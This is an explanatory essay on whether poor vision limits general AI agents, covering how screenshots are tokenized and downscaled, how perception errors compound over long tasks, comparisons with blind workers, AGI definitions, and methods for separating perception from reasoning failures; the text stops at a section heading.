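# Is Poor Vision a Serious Obstacle for General AI Agents?

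## How does an AI agent see what it is acting on?

An AI agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses an action, observes the result and repeats until the task ends. The environment may be a web browser, a whole desktop, a video game, or a kitchen with a robot arm in it. A general agent could take on most such tasks without being rebuilt for each one. The most general would be artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly all the cognitive work a person can, though definitions differ on whether that includes sight. Most agents that work on screens today run on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text, including commands such as clicks. People disagree about how much weak vision would hold a general agent back, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what reaches the model when an agent looks at something.

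### One cycle on a computer

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a developer guide for the company's Claude models, gives the example task "Save a picture of a cat to my desktop". The model given this task has no direct connection to the computer. A surrounding program, called the harness, supplies the model's observations, tools and memory and carries out its actions.

The harness captures the screen and sends the image to the model along with the request. The model returns structured text, such as "left click at (512, 742)", with the coordinates in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The harness moves the pointer there and clicks. Then it captures the screen again and sends the new image, which the model uses to choose the next action. The cycle repeats until the model replies without another action or the cycle reaches the developer's limit.

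Variations on this mostly differ in details, such as how the model specifies and groups its actions. Claude can return several actions at once, for instance a click, some typing and a request for a new screenshot, and the harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Google's documentation for its Gemini models describes a version in which the model places clicks on a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, whatever the shape of the screen, so a click at (450, 120) on a display of 1,440 by 900 pixels lands at (648, 108). OpenAI recommends a looser arrangement for GPT-6 Astra, in which the model writes a small program that operates the interface and can contain many clicks, loops and conditions. The model still receives screenshots after each short group of actions so that it can check the outcome.

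In all of these, the model works from still pictures. If a notification appears and vanishes between two screenshots, the model doesn't see it. Each screenshot also takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units in which a language model takes in its input), according to Anthropic, and some harnesses delete earlier screenshots on long tasks to save space.

### The same cycle with a robot

A robot arm working at a table follows the same cycle as an agent using a screen and mouse. For example, someone tells a robot to put the red mug on the shelf. A camera above the table or on the robot's wrist captures an image. The model receives the image, the instruction and usually the current angles of the joints, and it outputs a movement, such as shifting the gripper four centimeters forward and two down, turning it ten degrees and keeping it open. Motor controllers carry out the movement, the camera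 captures another image, and the next command can correct the last one.

In some robots, a single model, called a vision-language-action model, turns images and instructions into movements. In others, a vision-language model picks the next subtask, such as grasping a mug by its handle, and separate control software works out the motion.

Robots need more from vision than agents that work on a screen. A dialog box usually stays still while the model computes, but a rolling mug keeps moving, so robots often need to run the cycle several times a second or faster. A click needs only two coordinates, which a flat screenshot can provide, but a grasp needs a position in three dimensions, and a single ordinary camera frame does not record depth directly. The arm may also block the camera's view of the mug at the moment of the grasp.

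### From pixels to tokens

A language model represents each token of text as a vector, a long list of numbers, and an image must be converted to the same form. *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the usual three-part design. A vision encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. A projector converts those vectors to the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes these "visual tokens" together with the text of the request.

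The encoder treats a picture as a sequence of small squares, or patches. This approach became standard after *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a transformer, the type of network behind language models, could classify images very well from such a sequence. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the steps. The encoder cuts the image into squares of, say, 16 by 16 pixels and flattens each into a list of numbers. With three color values per pixel, the list has 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 entries. A learned linear projection turns the list into a vector, which at this stage depends on only one patch. The following layers use self-attention, which mixes information between patches, so the vector for a patch holding half a letter can reflect the neighboring patch that holds the other half.

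Many models then shorten the sequence. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures for Gemma 3, a Google model with public weights. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64-by-64 grid of 14-pixel patches and produces 4,096 vectors, one per patch. Averaging the vectors of neighboring patches reduces the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens, each representing 56 by 56 pixels.

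Alibaba's Qwen3-VL reduces the number of tokens less. Its 2-billion-parameter version uses 16-pixel patches, according to *ReLoop-UME* (2026), and the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a small network that compresses each block of two by two patches into one token. Each token therefore covers 32 by 32 pixels. Qwen3-VL also accepts images at their original resolution, so a larger picture yields more tokens. A few models have no separate encoder. *From Pixels to Words* (2026) describes a line of these "native" designs, which feed lightly processed patches straight into the language model.

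None of these designs needs a separate stage to transcribe the text or list the objects. The language model receives vectors, so what it writes about a button depends on what those vectors preserved. Detail lost from the vectors is one thing that can cause misreadings.

### A small icon on a large screen

Every visual token uses computation and costs money, so developers cap the size of an image. A picture that exceeds the cap must be shrunk before it reaches the encoder.

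Take a 4K display, 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, with a toolbar icon 16 pixels wide. If the software reduces the screenshot to a width of 1,568 pixels, the icon shrinks by the same factor:

16 × 1,568 / 3,840 ≈ 6.5 pixels

Shrinking the image reduces the icon from 256 pixels to about 43, leaving it less than half as wide as a 14-pixel patch. No later stage can recover the lost detail from the shrunken image.

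Anthropic's current documentation, *Vision*, limits images for its older models to 1,568 pixels on each side and 1,568 visual tokens in total, with one token for each block of 28 by 28 pixels. *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, also from Anthropic, explains that the token limit is nearly always the stricter one. A screenshot of 1,568 by 882 pixels would need 56 × 32 = 1,792 tokens, so it has to be reduced to 1,456 by 819. From Claude 4.7 onward, the limits are 2,576 pixels and 4,784 tokens.

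OpenAI measures images in patches of 32 × 32 pixels. At the "high" setting, GPT-6 Astra receives at most 2,500 patches per image. At "original", which OpenAI recommends for computer use, a 4K screenshot keeps its full size and takes up 120 × 68 = 8,160 patches.

| Model and setting | 4K screenshot becomes | Patch width | Icon width | Icon as share of patch width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple example above | 1,568 × 882 | 14 px | 6.5 px | 47% |
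| Claude, before 4.7 | 1,456 × 819 | 28 px | 6.1 px | 22% |
| Claude, 4.7 and later | 2,576 × 1,449 | 28 px | 10.7 px | 38% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "high" | about 2,104 × 1,184 | 32 px | 8.8 px | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra, "original" | 3,840 × 2,160 | 32 px | 16 px | 50% |

The last column is only a rough guide. The 14-pixel patch in the first row is an encoder's raw patch, before any merging, while the blocks that Anthropic and OpenAI count may already combine several patches. An icon smaller than a patch isn't necessarily lost, because the patch's vector depends on every pixel inside it. But the same vector also has to represent the icon's surroundings, and the icon may be split across two or four patches.

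Google's *Media resolution* gives image budgets in tokens, without pixel sizes. It allots each image between 280 and 2,240 tokens on Gemini 3 and 4 and recommends the top level for computer use. If those 2,240 tokens cover a 4K screen evenly, each token covers a square about 61 screen pixels wide. By the same calculation, the squares are about 42 pixels wide for the newer Claude models and 32 for GPT-6 Astra at the "original" setting.

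Older systems were coarser in a different way. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o shrinks a large image until its short side is 768 pixels, which leaves the icon 5.7 pixels wide, and then counts tiles of 512 pixels. In *AGI Is Coming... Right After AI Learns to Play Wordle*, Shekkizhar and Cosentino (2025) worked out that an OpenAI agent of that period probably received each Wordle screenshot in four such tiles, with seams through the middle of the board.

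A developer can avoid much of the shrinking by lowering the display's resolution. An agent often has a virtual display to itself, and Anthropic suggests setting it to 1,280 by 720 or 1,024 by 768 for general desktop work. The icon then keeps its 16 pixels, but less fits on the screen. Claude's tools also include a zoom, which captures one region of the display at full resolution.

When a screenshot has been shrunk, the harness must scale the model's click coordinates back up. If a 4K screen is reduced to a width of 1,456 pixels, a click at the middle of the picture has x = 728, which the harness must multiply by 3,840 / 1,456 to get 1,920, the middle of the screen. A one-pixel error in the model's answer becomes 2.6 pixels on the display. If the harness skips the multiplication, the click lands far to the left, even though the model located its target correctly. Anthropic's *Best practices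 for computer and browser use with Claude* treats correct scaling as the first thing to get right.

### Perception, grounding and reasoning

Suppose an agent is filling in a web form to change a delivery address. The form has two buttons at the bottom, "Save draft" and "Submit". "Submit" is gray because the phone number field is still empty.

Perception is extracting the objects, text, positions, relations and changes present in the image. Here it should yield an empty field labeled "Phone" and two buttons, one of them gray. Reasoning is inferring, planning and deciding from the extracted information. The agent infers that "Submit" is inactive because a required field is empty, and decides to enter the number first. Grounding turns a description such as "the Submit button" into the right location, say (1130, 642). After the click, the agent uses perception again to check whether a confirmation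 has appeared.

A perception error is a failure that starts with the agent misreading or missing something visible. If the agent mistakes a gray button for an active one and clicks it five times, that is a perception error, even though the clicking looks like bad planning. If it sees that the button is gray and clicks anyway, the error is in its reasoning. The distinction can be hard to draw because a practiced user who sees a gray button infers that it is "not available yet" without noticing the inference.

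Researchers divide the cycle in different ways. Shekkizhar and Cosentino use perception, reasoning and action, and they count clicking at coordinates as action, so grounding is not a separate stage. Liu, Zhong and Shi (2026) separate observing, grounding, acting and verifying in *TACTILE*, a software layer for desktop agents. They point out that a step can fail for reasons other than the model's vision or judgment, such as an outdated screenshot, a mistake in converting coordinates, or an application that did not respond.

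### What an agent can have besides a picture

A screenshot leaves out much of the information that software holds about itself. Liu and colleagues give the example of the word "Send" on a screen. The picture is usually not enough to determine whether the word belongs to an enabled button, or what should change when someone presses it. Vulkan's *Setting Realistic Expectations*, a guide for graphics programmers, makes the same point about debugging from screenshots, where two quite different faults can produce the same flicker.

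Much of the missing information is available in the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the interface that operating systems and browsers provide for the screen readers blind people use. According to Cloudflare's */accessibilityTree*, it lists each element's role, name, value and state. Playwright, a tool for automating browsers, represents the button from the form as a line of text with its role, its name "Submit" and a reference, e12. The agent returns a command to click e12, and the harness finds the element. The agent needs neither the image nor the coordinates, and if the tree records that the button is disabled, the agent doesn't have to infer this from a shade of gray.

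Anthropic's *Browser use tool* supports both methods. The guide recommends references wherever the page has a usable tree, and screenshots with coordinates for content the tree does not describe, such as canvas drawings, embedded video or a remote desktop inside the page. Anthropic's tool for the whole desktop uses only screenshots and coordinates. Where the tree is insufficient, TACTILE first uses text recognition software to find words on the screen and their positions, before falling back on the model's own vision.

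An agent can also read a web page's code or run a script inside the page. Or it can skip the visual interface and use an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. An agent that books a meeting through a calendar's API doesn't need to find a button on the screen.

Robots can also supplement camera images with other sensors. Depth cameras and laser scanners measure the distance to nearby surfaces, which software would otherwise have to infer from an ordinary image. Touch and force sensors in the gripper register contact and pressure, even when the closed fingers hide the mug from the camera. These sensors return measurements without identifying objects, so unless someone has tagged or mapped the objects in advance, the robot's software still has to work out which surfaces belong to the mug.

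## Why would poor vision impair a general agent, and why might it not?

The argument that weak sight would hold a general agent back has four premises:

1. A general agent must be able to do the work that people do.
2. For much of that work, the agent can find out the current state of things only by looking.
3. Small visual errors compound over long tasks.
4. No substitute for sight is both cheap and complete.

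If all four hold, a general agent with poor vision would fail at a large part of its work or need help with it. This conclusion is practical and doesn't settle whether such an agent would be intelligent. Some people who seem to reject the argument are really answering that question.

Different people defend different parts of the argument that poor vision would impair a general agent. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed in 2005 judging machines by the jobs they could do. Zhuang Liu, a computer vision researcher at Princeton, argues that a robot, a laboratory assistant or a medical system cannot rely on people to keep describing the world to it. His argument appears in *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues, 2026), which collects the views of researchers from 14 institutions. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) write in *A Definition of AGI*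 that weak visual reasoning limits what agents can do in complex digital environments.

The word "only" in the second premise is easier to defend for kitchen tasks than for office tasks. A calendar appointment is stored in a database as well as shown on the screen, so an agent may be able to find it without reading the screen. Spills on a kitchen floor aren't recorded in a database, so the agent doesn't have that alternative.

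In *Computer Use*, the computer scientist Yu Su (2025) argues that errors compound when an agent operates a computer, because it takes a long series of actions that change the state of the software. Su argues that there are more chances for error than in a chat, and that errors are less acceptable. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about substitutes they call "capability contortions", in which developers use a system's strengths to cover for its weaknesses, such as long inputs in place of long-term memory, or search in place of reliable recall. Feeding an agent text because it reads images badly would be a similar case, though they do not discuss it.

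### What compounding does over 318 steps

A realistic task length comes from *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks on which Claude Opus 4.7 averages 318 steps. Suppose that at every step the agent has a 1% chance of a misreading that ruins the task. Suppose also that these chances are independent and that nothing can repair the damage. The share of runs that stay intact is

0.99^318 ≈ 0.04

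or about 4%. If the chance is 0.1% per step, the share is 0.999^318 ≈ 0.73, or 73%. On a test of single images these two agents would score 99% and 99.9%, and few people would care about the difference.

Both agents would do better on shorter tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averages 46 steps per task on another benchmark, MyPCBench. Over that many steps, the first agent would make no errors 63% of the time and the second 96%.

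Agents sometimes notice that a page looks wrong and go back, so the assumption that nothing can repair the damage is too pessimistic. If an agent catches a fraction c of its misreadings in time and undoes their effects, a misreading rate of e per step becomes an effective rate of e × (1 − c). For example, an agent that misreads 1% of screens but catches and undoes 90% of those errors has an effective rate of 0.1%, the same as an agent that misreads 0.1% of screens and catches none of its errors.

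| Misreadings per step | Share caught and repaired | Runs intact after 318 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | 4% |
| 1% | 19% | 7% |
| 1% | 50% | 20% |
| 1% | 90% | 73% |
| 0.1% | none | 73% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 97% |

The table ignores the extra steps that repairs take. The 19% comes from *ReflectPO* (2026), in which a stronger model marked the errors that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, made on two sets of tool-use tasks. Qwen3-8B later corrected about 19% of its wrong steps. Larger models may well do better, and these were errors of all kinds, but the result suggests that correcting nine in ten errors would be difficult.

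An agent also has to catch an error before it does lasting harm. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) models a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a contaminated run has a chance r of recovering and a chance b of failing for good. The share of errors that end in recovery is about r / (r + b), so recovering from nine in ten requires r to be nine times b. If b is 5%, the value the paper uses for illustration, r has to be 45% per step. In practice, b varies widely. A wrong date in a draft email does no harm until the agent sends it, perhaps fifty steps later, but a robot that misjudges the edge of a table and lets go of a glass has no time to correct the mistake.

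Visual errors can be especially hard to catch because the agent often checks its work with the same vision that caused them. If a model reads a 6 as an 8 because the digit is only a few pixels high in the screenshot, it will probably misread the digit again when it rechecks the same screenshot. The agent needs other evidence, such as a zoomed image or an error message that it can read.

### Errors are not independent

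If errors are not independent, an agent can complete more or fewer long tasks than the assumption of independence predicts. Suppose a model misreads 1% of screens on average, but only because it cannot read one application at all, and one task in a hundred takes place entirely in that application. Then misreadings cause only 1% of runs to fail, however long the runs are. If the same number of misreadings is spread evenly, so that every run contains about three, and any one of them makes the run fail, every run fails. An average error rate is therefore not enough to predict how an agent will do on long tasks.

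Measurements of real agents show that errors cluster strongly. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that in computer use, a step was wrong 58.1% of the time after a wrong step and 5.3% of the time after a correct one. If the chance of error depended only on the previous step, 318 steps would contain about 15 separate runs of errors, averaging 2.4 steps each. Agents complete some tasks of that length, so most wrong steps cannot be fatal.

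Still, across all task types in the same study, 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never recovered to solve the task, and in 38.5% the agent's reasoning never flagged the error. Hard tasks probably explain part of this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that, in such data, harder tasks both cause more first mistakes and make recovery more difficult.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested the compounding formula on 23,392 runs by ten models. One of them, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. If errors were independent, it should have completed about 0.758^4 ≈ 33% of tasks four times as long, but it completed only 22.2%. The paper's explanation is that an agent tends to persist in a mistake once it has made one. However, the average over all ten models fell less than the formula predicts. It was 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, compared with a prediction of about 34%,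 and it stayed at 52.1% on very long ones.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, treats independent compounding of errors as a useful starting assumption that the evidence has not confirmed. It describes runs as tending either to go fine or to go badly wrong. That seems fair. Errors do hurt performance on long tasks, but how much depends on what the agent does after the first one. None of these studies separates misreadings from other mistakes, so the 1% in the calculation above is still an assumption about vision, not a measurement.

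### The case that sight is a separate skill

Blind people write software, practice law and teach at universities. They are clearly generally intelligent, and they do much of their work on computers, using a keyboard and a screen reader that speaks the text and controls described in the accessibility tree. If a person can do skilled work this way, an AI that reads text far faster than any person should be able to as well.

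David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, defends the much more general claim that thought doesn't require senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), he imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had senses or even mental images. It could still judge that one plus one is two and prove that there are infinitely many primes. It could also think about its own existence and speculate about what causes its thoughts.

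Chalmers argues that a being that thinks without senses is conceivable, and that what is conceivable is possible unless something specific rules it out. The theory that all concepts consist partly of sensory experience might rule it out, but Chalmers finds this plausible for the concept of red and much less so for the concept of two. A thinker that also receives text could learn about particular people and substances from what others write, much as most of us know about Barack Obama from the news.

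Some evidence suggests that text conveys more about the visual world than one might expect. Chalmers notes that GPT-4 scored about the same on standardized exams with and without image input. He also cites work by the computational linguist Ellie Pavlick and colleagues, in which models trained on text about colors developed internal representations arranged very similarly to those of models that had also processed images. The exam result is weak evidence, because a test designed around written questions requires little vision. The color result is more interesting, but an agent can know how orange relates to red without being able to tell whether the button in front of it is orange.

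*Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) argues that current systems are already generally intelligent. It answers critics who think intelligence requires a body by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech, and concludes that "Motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence." Hawking's example shows that a mind can do without most ways of acting. But because he could see, it is little evidence about whether a mind can do without sight.

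Some people who followed Claude's long attempts to finish Pokémon Red came to a similar view about vision. They consider the ability to read pixelated graphics separate from general reasoning, but concede that it seems connected to spatial navigation, which looks much more like part of intelligence.

Even physical skill can require little vision. In the white paper by Kataoka and colleagues, Deva Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University notes that most demonstrations of walking robots, including backflips, run on "blind" controllers, which use measurements of the robot's own joints and posture but no camera input. People also find the right key in a pocket by touch. Ramanan has heard roboticists call vision the least important signal for their field, but he disagrees because images hold far more information about the surroundings than joint sensors do. For example, a robot that can do a backflip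 without a camera still needs some way to locate stairs.

Many current models have a vision encoder attached to a language model, so a developer might also hope to fix poor vision by replacing a weak encoder and leaving the rest alone. Kataoka and colleagues suggest that this is harder than it looks, because image features, captions, instructions and reasoning are so entangled in trained models that researchers struggle to tell which abilities come from vision and which from language.

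Better vision might also help less than its advocates expect. Su lists several other reasons why computer work is hard for AI. Even an agent with perfect vision would have to learn each application's rules, a user's habits, and which approvals a company requires for a purchase.

### How far the comparison with blind people goes

Blind people can rely on their other senses. A blind cook can feel the edge of the counter and hear the water boil. Helen Keller, whom philosophers sometimes mention in this debate, had touch, smell, taste and the bodily senses, and, as Chalmers points out, she was not born deaf or blind. But a desktop agent that works from screenshots often has only vision to rely on, unless its developer supplies the accessibility tree or other text.

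Blind workers' tools and surroundings are also adapted to them. Screen readers work well because programmers label buttons, which laws and standards in many countries push them to do. Braille displays, guide dogs, training and sighted colleagues help with much of what screen readers don't cover. The success of blind workers is good evidence that substitutes for sight can work, but these adaptations took decades and cost money, so it is weaker evidence that such substitutes are cheap.

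The most important difference is that blind people know when they are missing visual information. A blind user who reaches an unlabeled image knows it is there, and can ask someone about it or try another route. A better comparison for a model with weak vision would be someone with badly blurred vision who believes it is perfect, because the model may report that a grayed-out button is active, show no doubt, and carry on.

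This difference matters for the compounding calculation. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026), which provides recordings for comparing computer-use agents with blind and low-vision users, notes that working by keyboard and screen reader generally takes more actions. If an agent working this way needs 636 steps instead of 318, but exact text cuts the rate of fatal misreadings from 1% to 0.1% per step, the share of intact runs is 0.999^636 ≈ 53%, against 4% for the agent that takes the shorter route with unreliable vision. The numbers are invented, but they show why having no vision and a good text channel can be better than having poor vision and trusting it. On this reading, the example of blind people supports the view that an agent can manage without sight, but gives little reason to think it can rely on poor sight.

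Blind people cannot drive taxis or inspect paintwork, but this does not reflect on their intelligence. Still, a general agent that could not do these jobs would lack something its developers probably wanted. A fair response is that no sighted person can do every job either, so this argument holds AI to a standard that no human meets. Whether that standard is reasonable depends on what "general" means.

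### What the definitions of AGI require

*What is AGI?* (2013), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes Nilsson's "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to completely automate economically important jobs, even if employers don't actually hand those jobs over. Nilsson's lecture slides list occupations including computer programmer and financial examiner, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper. Cleaning an unfamiliar hotel room or carrying shingles across a roof requires good perception, which for a machine would almost certainly include vision. Under the employment test, the first premise is true by definition.

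MIRI leaned toward this test but admitted it was a little unfair, since no single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. The same article describes the "coffee test", in which a robot must enter an ordinary American house and work out how to make coffee. The robot has to find the machine, the buttons and the coffee, so poor vision alone would probably make it fail.

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by cognitive ability instead. To count as AGI, a system must match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at them. Following a standard theory of human intelligence, they divide cognition into ten domains, including Visual Processing, and give each 10% of the total score. Another domain, Working Memory, includes some tasks that require sight, such as remembering a set of images or answering questions about a long video.

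| Ability | Maximum | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual perception | 4% | 0% | 2% |
| Visual generation | 3% | 0% | 2% |
| Visual reasoning | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Spatial scanning | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| **Visual Processing, total** | **10%** | **0%** | **4%** |
| Visual working memory | 4% | 0% | 1% |
| **All ten domains** | **100%** | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave no results for newer models. The weights are of more lasting interest. A system with no marks in Visual Processing and visual working memory but full marks everywhere else would score 86%. The maximum for a system without sight would be lower, because some tests of speed and of memory across senses also use images. A blind professor would lose the same points. That is a problem if the score is meant to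 show who is generally intelligent, but less of one if it is reported as a profile of abilities, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

They also warn that a total score can hide a crippling weakness. A system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage, and would then suffer from a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) applies this idea by replacing the ordinary average with a geometric mean, which multiplies scores together instead of adding them. On vision, GPT-5 earned half the available points for perception, two thirds for generation and none for reasoning or scanning. The weighted average of these scores is about 40 out of 100. The weighted geometric mean is 1.1, and would be zero if each zero score were not replaced with a tiny positive number. So the same test results make GPT-5's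 vision look mediocre or almost absent, depending on how far one thinks strength in one visual skill can make up for weakness in another.

Other writers treat perception as less central to intelligence. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) adopts the ten domains and groups most of them into two main components of intelligence, but assigns visual and auditory processing to neither.

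Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". That boundary is hard to draw for an AI. A poor camera is clearly a sensor problem, and failing to follow a path through a maze is a problem of the mind, but the software that shrinks a screenshot until an icon blurs sits between the sensor and the mind and isn't part of either.

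They also distinguish AGI from "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. The first premise fits Replacement AI much better than it fits AGI as they define it.

Arguments about AGI often shift between such definitions. Chen and colleagues start by defining AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Daniel Story objects that they later dismiss the demand for a body as biased toward humans, although their own definition uses humans as the standard. Arguments about sight can make the same shift. If the standard is what humans can do, it includes interpreting a scene.

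*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) sets no threshold for generality. It treats an intelligence as general if it can achieve many different goals in many kinds of environment, and predicts that AI will combine superhuman abilities with surprising failures. On that account, poor vision puts some goals and environments beyond an agent's reach but not others, and the useful question is how many it rules out.

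### Could intelligence come from vision?

Kataoka and colleagues consider a more ambitious role for vision than supplying information to a system that is already intelligent. A system might acquire general intelligence by learning from images and video, much as language models acquired broad abilities by learning to predict text, with language added later or alongside. They call this idea visual general intelligence. Google DeepMind lists their white paper among its publications, although only one of the 21 authors, Robert Geirhos, works there.

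One reason to think vision matters is that eyes have existed for roughly half a billion years, and animals behaved intelligently long before anyone spoke. Another is that text leaves things out. Shangzhe Wu and Jiajun Wu observe that people have never described much of how the physical world behaves, such as how a particular stroller folds or how dough responds to a rolling pin. Video records such things even if no one has described them. To predict the next moment of a video well enough, a model might have to learn about objects, motion and cause.

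Geirhos offers the most concrete evidence. Veo 3, a Google video-generation model, can outline objects, detect edges and solve some simple mazes, although nobody trained it specifically for these tasks. Geirhos compares this to early language models, whose abilities also went beyond their training task.

The white paper also gives good reasons for caution. Wu and Wu point out that a model that generates a convincing video of a falling cup has learned what falling cups look like, but may represent nothing about mass or friction. Yilun Du of Harvard cites a classic experiment in which pairs of kittens saw almost the same things, but only the kittens whose own movement changed the view learned to use their sight normally to guide their actions, so watching may not be enough even for learning to see. The paper concludes that it may be premature to ask whether visual intelligence has become a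 path to general intelligence, and that researchers should first establish whether intelligence emerges from visual experience at all.

If the ambitious idea is right, poor vision in today's models could be a symptom of a deeper gap. A model that misjudges which block supports which in a photograph might also lack the knowledge of support that it needs to plan a stack, and a better encoder would not supply that knowledge. The practical argument does not depend on this idea, because even an agent whose intelligence came entirely from text would get stuck if it could not find a small gray button it needed.

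### What would count as evidence

The most direct test, called oracle perception, is to give an agent a correct description of each scene so that it doesn't have to rely on its own vision. If it then succeeds much more often, poor vision was causing many of the agent's failures. Little or no improvement would mean that the failures come from planning, memory or knowledge, and that better vision would not help much.

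A sharp rise would support the impairment argument, but whether the agent needs its own vision would still depend on where the description comes from. If ordinary software can produce it cheaply for most jobs, vision is replaceable in the way its critics suggest. If only a person looking at the scene can produce it, Liu is right that an independent agent must see for itself.

Researchers could also test whether visual errors compound over long tasks. They could give the same agent two versions of each task, one with screenshots and one with exact text, and measure the gap in performance between them. If errors compound, the gap should be much wider on tasks of a few hundred steps than on tasks of twenty. A gap that stays about the same would suggest that agents catch most of their misreadings before they matter.

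It would also help to know how often models recognize that they cannot make something out. An agent that flags an unreadable label and looks for another source is much like a skilled blind worker. If agents usually guess and continue, the comparison with blind people fails in the most important respect.

The idea that intelligence can come from vision would have stronger support if training a model on video improved its performance on problems posed entirely in words more than training it on additional text with the same amount of computation. Success on more visual tasks would not be enough. If text-only models keep matching models trained on video, even on written problems about space and motion, Chalmers's view that thought can do without the senses will look more relevant to real machines.

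## How can a failure to see be told apart from a failure to reason?

A model that gets a visual puzzle wrong may have misread the picture, or read it correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion. The wrong answer alone doesn't show which. Researchers have four main ways to find out. They can replace the picture with a correct description, make the model describe the picture before it solves the puzzle, ask it separate questions about what the picture contains, or read its written reasoning and look for the first mistake. Most of this work uses puzzles and games because the experimenter knows exactly what is in the picture.

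### Replacing the picture with a correct description

Oracle perception works best when software generates the scene, because a program that draws a game board, for example, already stores the position of every piece. The model can be tested once with the images and once with a text list of those positions. The difference between the two scores is an estimate of how much the model's vision lowers its score.

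The result depends on what the description contains. For a maze, "there is a wall at row 3, column 4" reports what the picture shows, while "the exit is six steps away" also requires searching for a path. If a model improves after reading the second sentence, it has had less to plan as well as less to see. A description can also be correct but nearly useless. A 64 by 64 grid of colored cells can be recorded perfectly as 4,096 numbers, but few people could spot a rotated L-shape in them.

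Memory complicates this further, because an agent that forgets where a door was can look as if it never saw the door. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) address this in *lmgame-Bench* by building separate modules for perception, memory and reasoning around a model that plays six popular video games, so they can switch each module on or off and compare the scores.

### Describing first and solving second

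Most pictures don't come with a correct description, but a model can write one. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used this method on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. People find most of the puzzles easy. Wang and colleagues suspected that AI models scored low because they saw the grids poorly, whereas many researchers had blamed weak reasoning.

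Their procedure has two stages. In the first, the model sees one image at a time and describes its objects, colors and shapes, so it can't describe how one grid turned into the other. In the second, it receives the whole puzzle along with these descriptions and tries to solve it. The experimenters compare the result with the same model's score when it solves the puzzle in a single stage. The paper mostly refers to the second stage as reasoning from descriptions, but under the paper's formal definition the model also receives the images.

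The experiment used three sets of puzzles. Mini-ARC is a version of ARC with smaller grids and fewer colors. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver sees two groups of line drawings, and the drawings in one group share a concept that the other group lacks. The solver then decides which group a new drawing belongs to. In ACRE, some objects make a board light up, and the solver infers from six scenes what will happen in new ones.

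Describing the images first raised the scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, from 8.05% to 20.13% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, Wang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5, a weaker open model from 2023. It scored 22% when it answered in a single step, 34.5% when it worked from its own descriptions, and 82.5% when it worked from GPT-4o's. GPT-4o alone scored 93%.

The ACRE result is the most impressive of these. Better descriptions closed about 60 points of the 71-point gap between LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o, so LLaVA-1.5 could evidently do most of the inference once it knew what was in the scenes. The reverse experiment, in which GPT-4o reasons from LLaVA-1.5's poor descriptions, is missing. It would have measured how far strong reasoning can make up for poor vision.

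Wang and colleagues go too far when they write that any gain a model gets from its own descriptions must come from easing the perception problem. They reason that the procedure leaves the difficulty of finding the rule unchanged. But the model also spends more computation on each image, and it ends up with the puzzle in words, the form in which language models have had the most practice at reasoning. The descriptions may also solve part of the puzzle. In an ARC grid, deciding that four cells form "a square in the corner" is often much of the solution. Having the model describe each image separately stops it from stating the rule early, but the model can still choose words that make the rule simple. This worry is smaller for ACRE, where the scenes contain a few distinct objects and the model still has to do the inference after listing them.

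Nor did the procedure come close to solving Mini-ARC. GPT-4o still failed about four puzzles in five.

The models were already old when the paper appeared in December 2025. Newer models solve nearly all of the original puzzles. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 set, and 95.0% on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2. These scores don't show that the sight problem has gone away, because a model can take the test without seeing anything. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, checked Google's Gemini 3, the prompt contained the grids as arrays of integers, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Wang and colleagues, however, assume that most frontier models take such tests as vision-language models. If a model received numbers, its failures can't be due to misread pictures, and its successes don't show whether it can read them.

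### Looking for the first mistake

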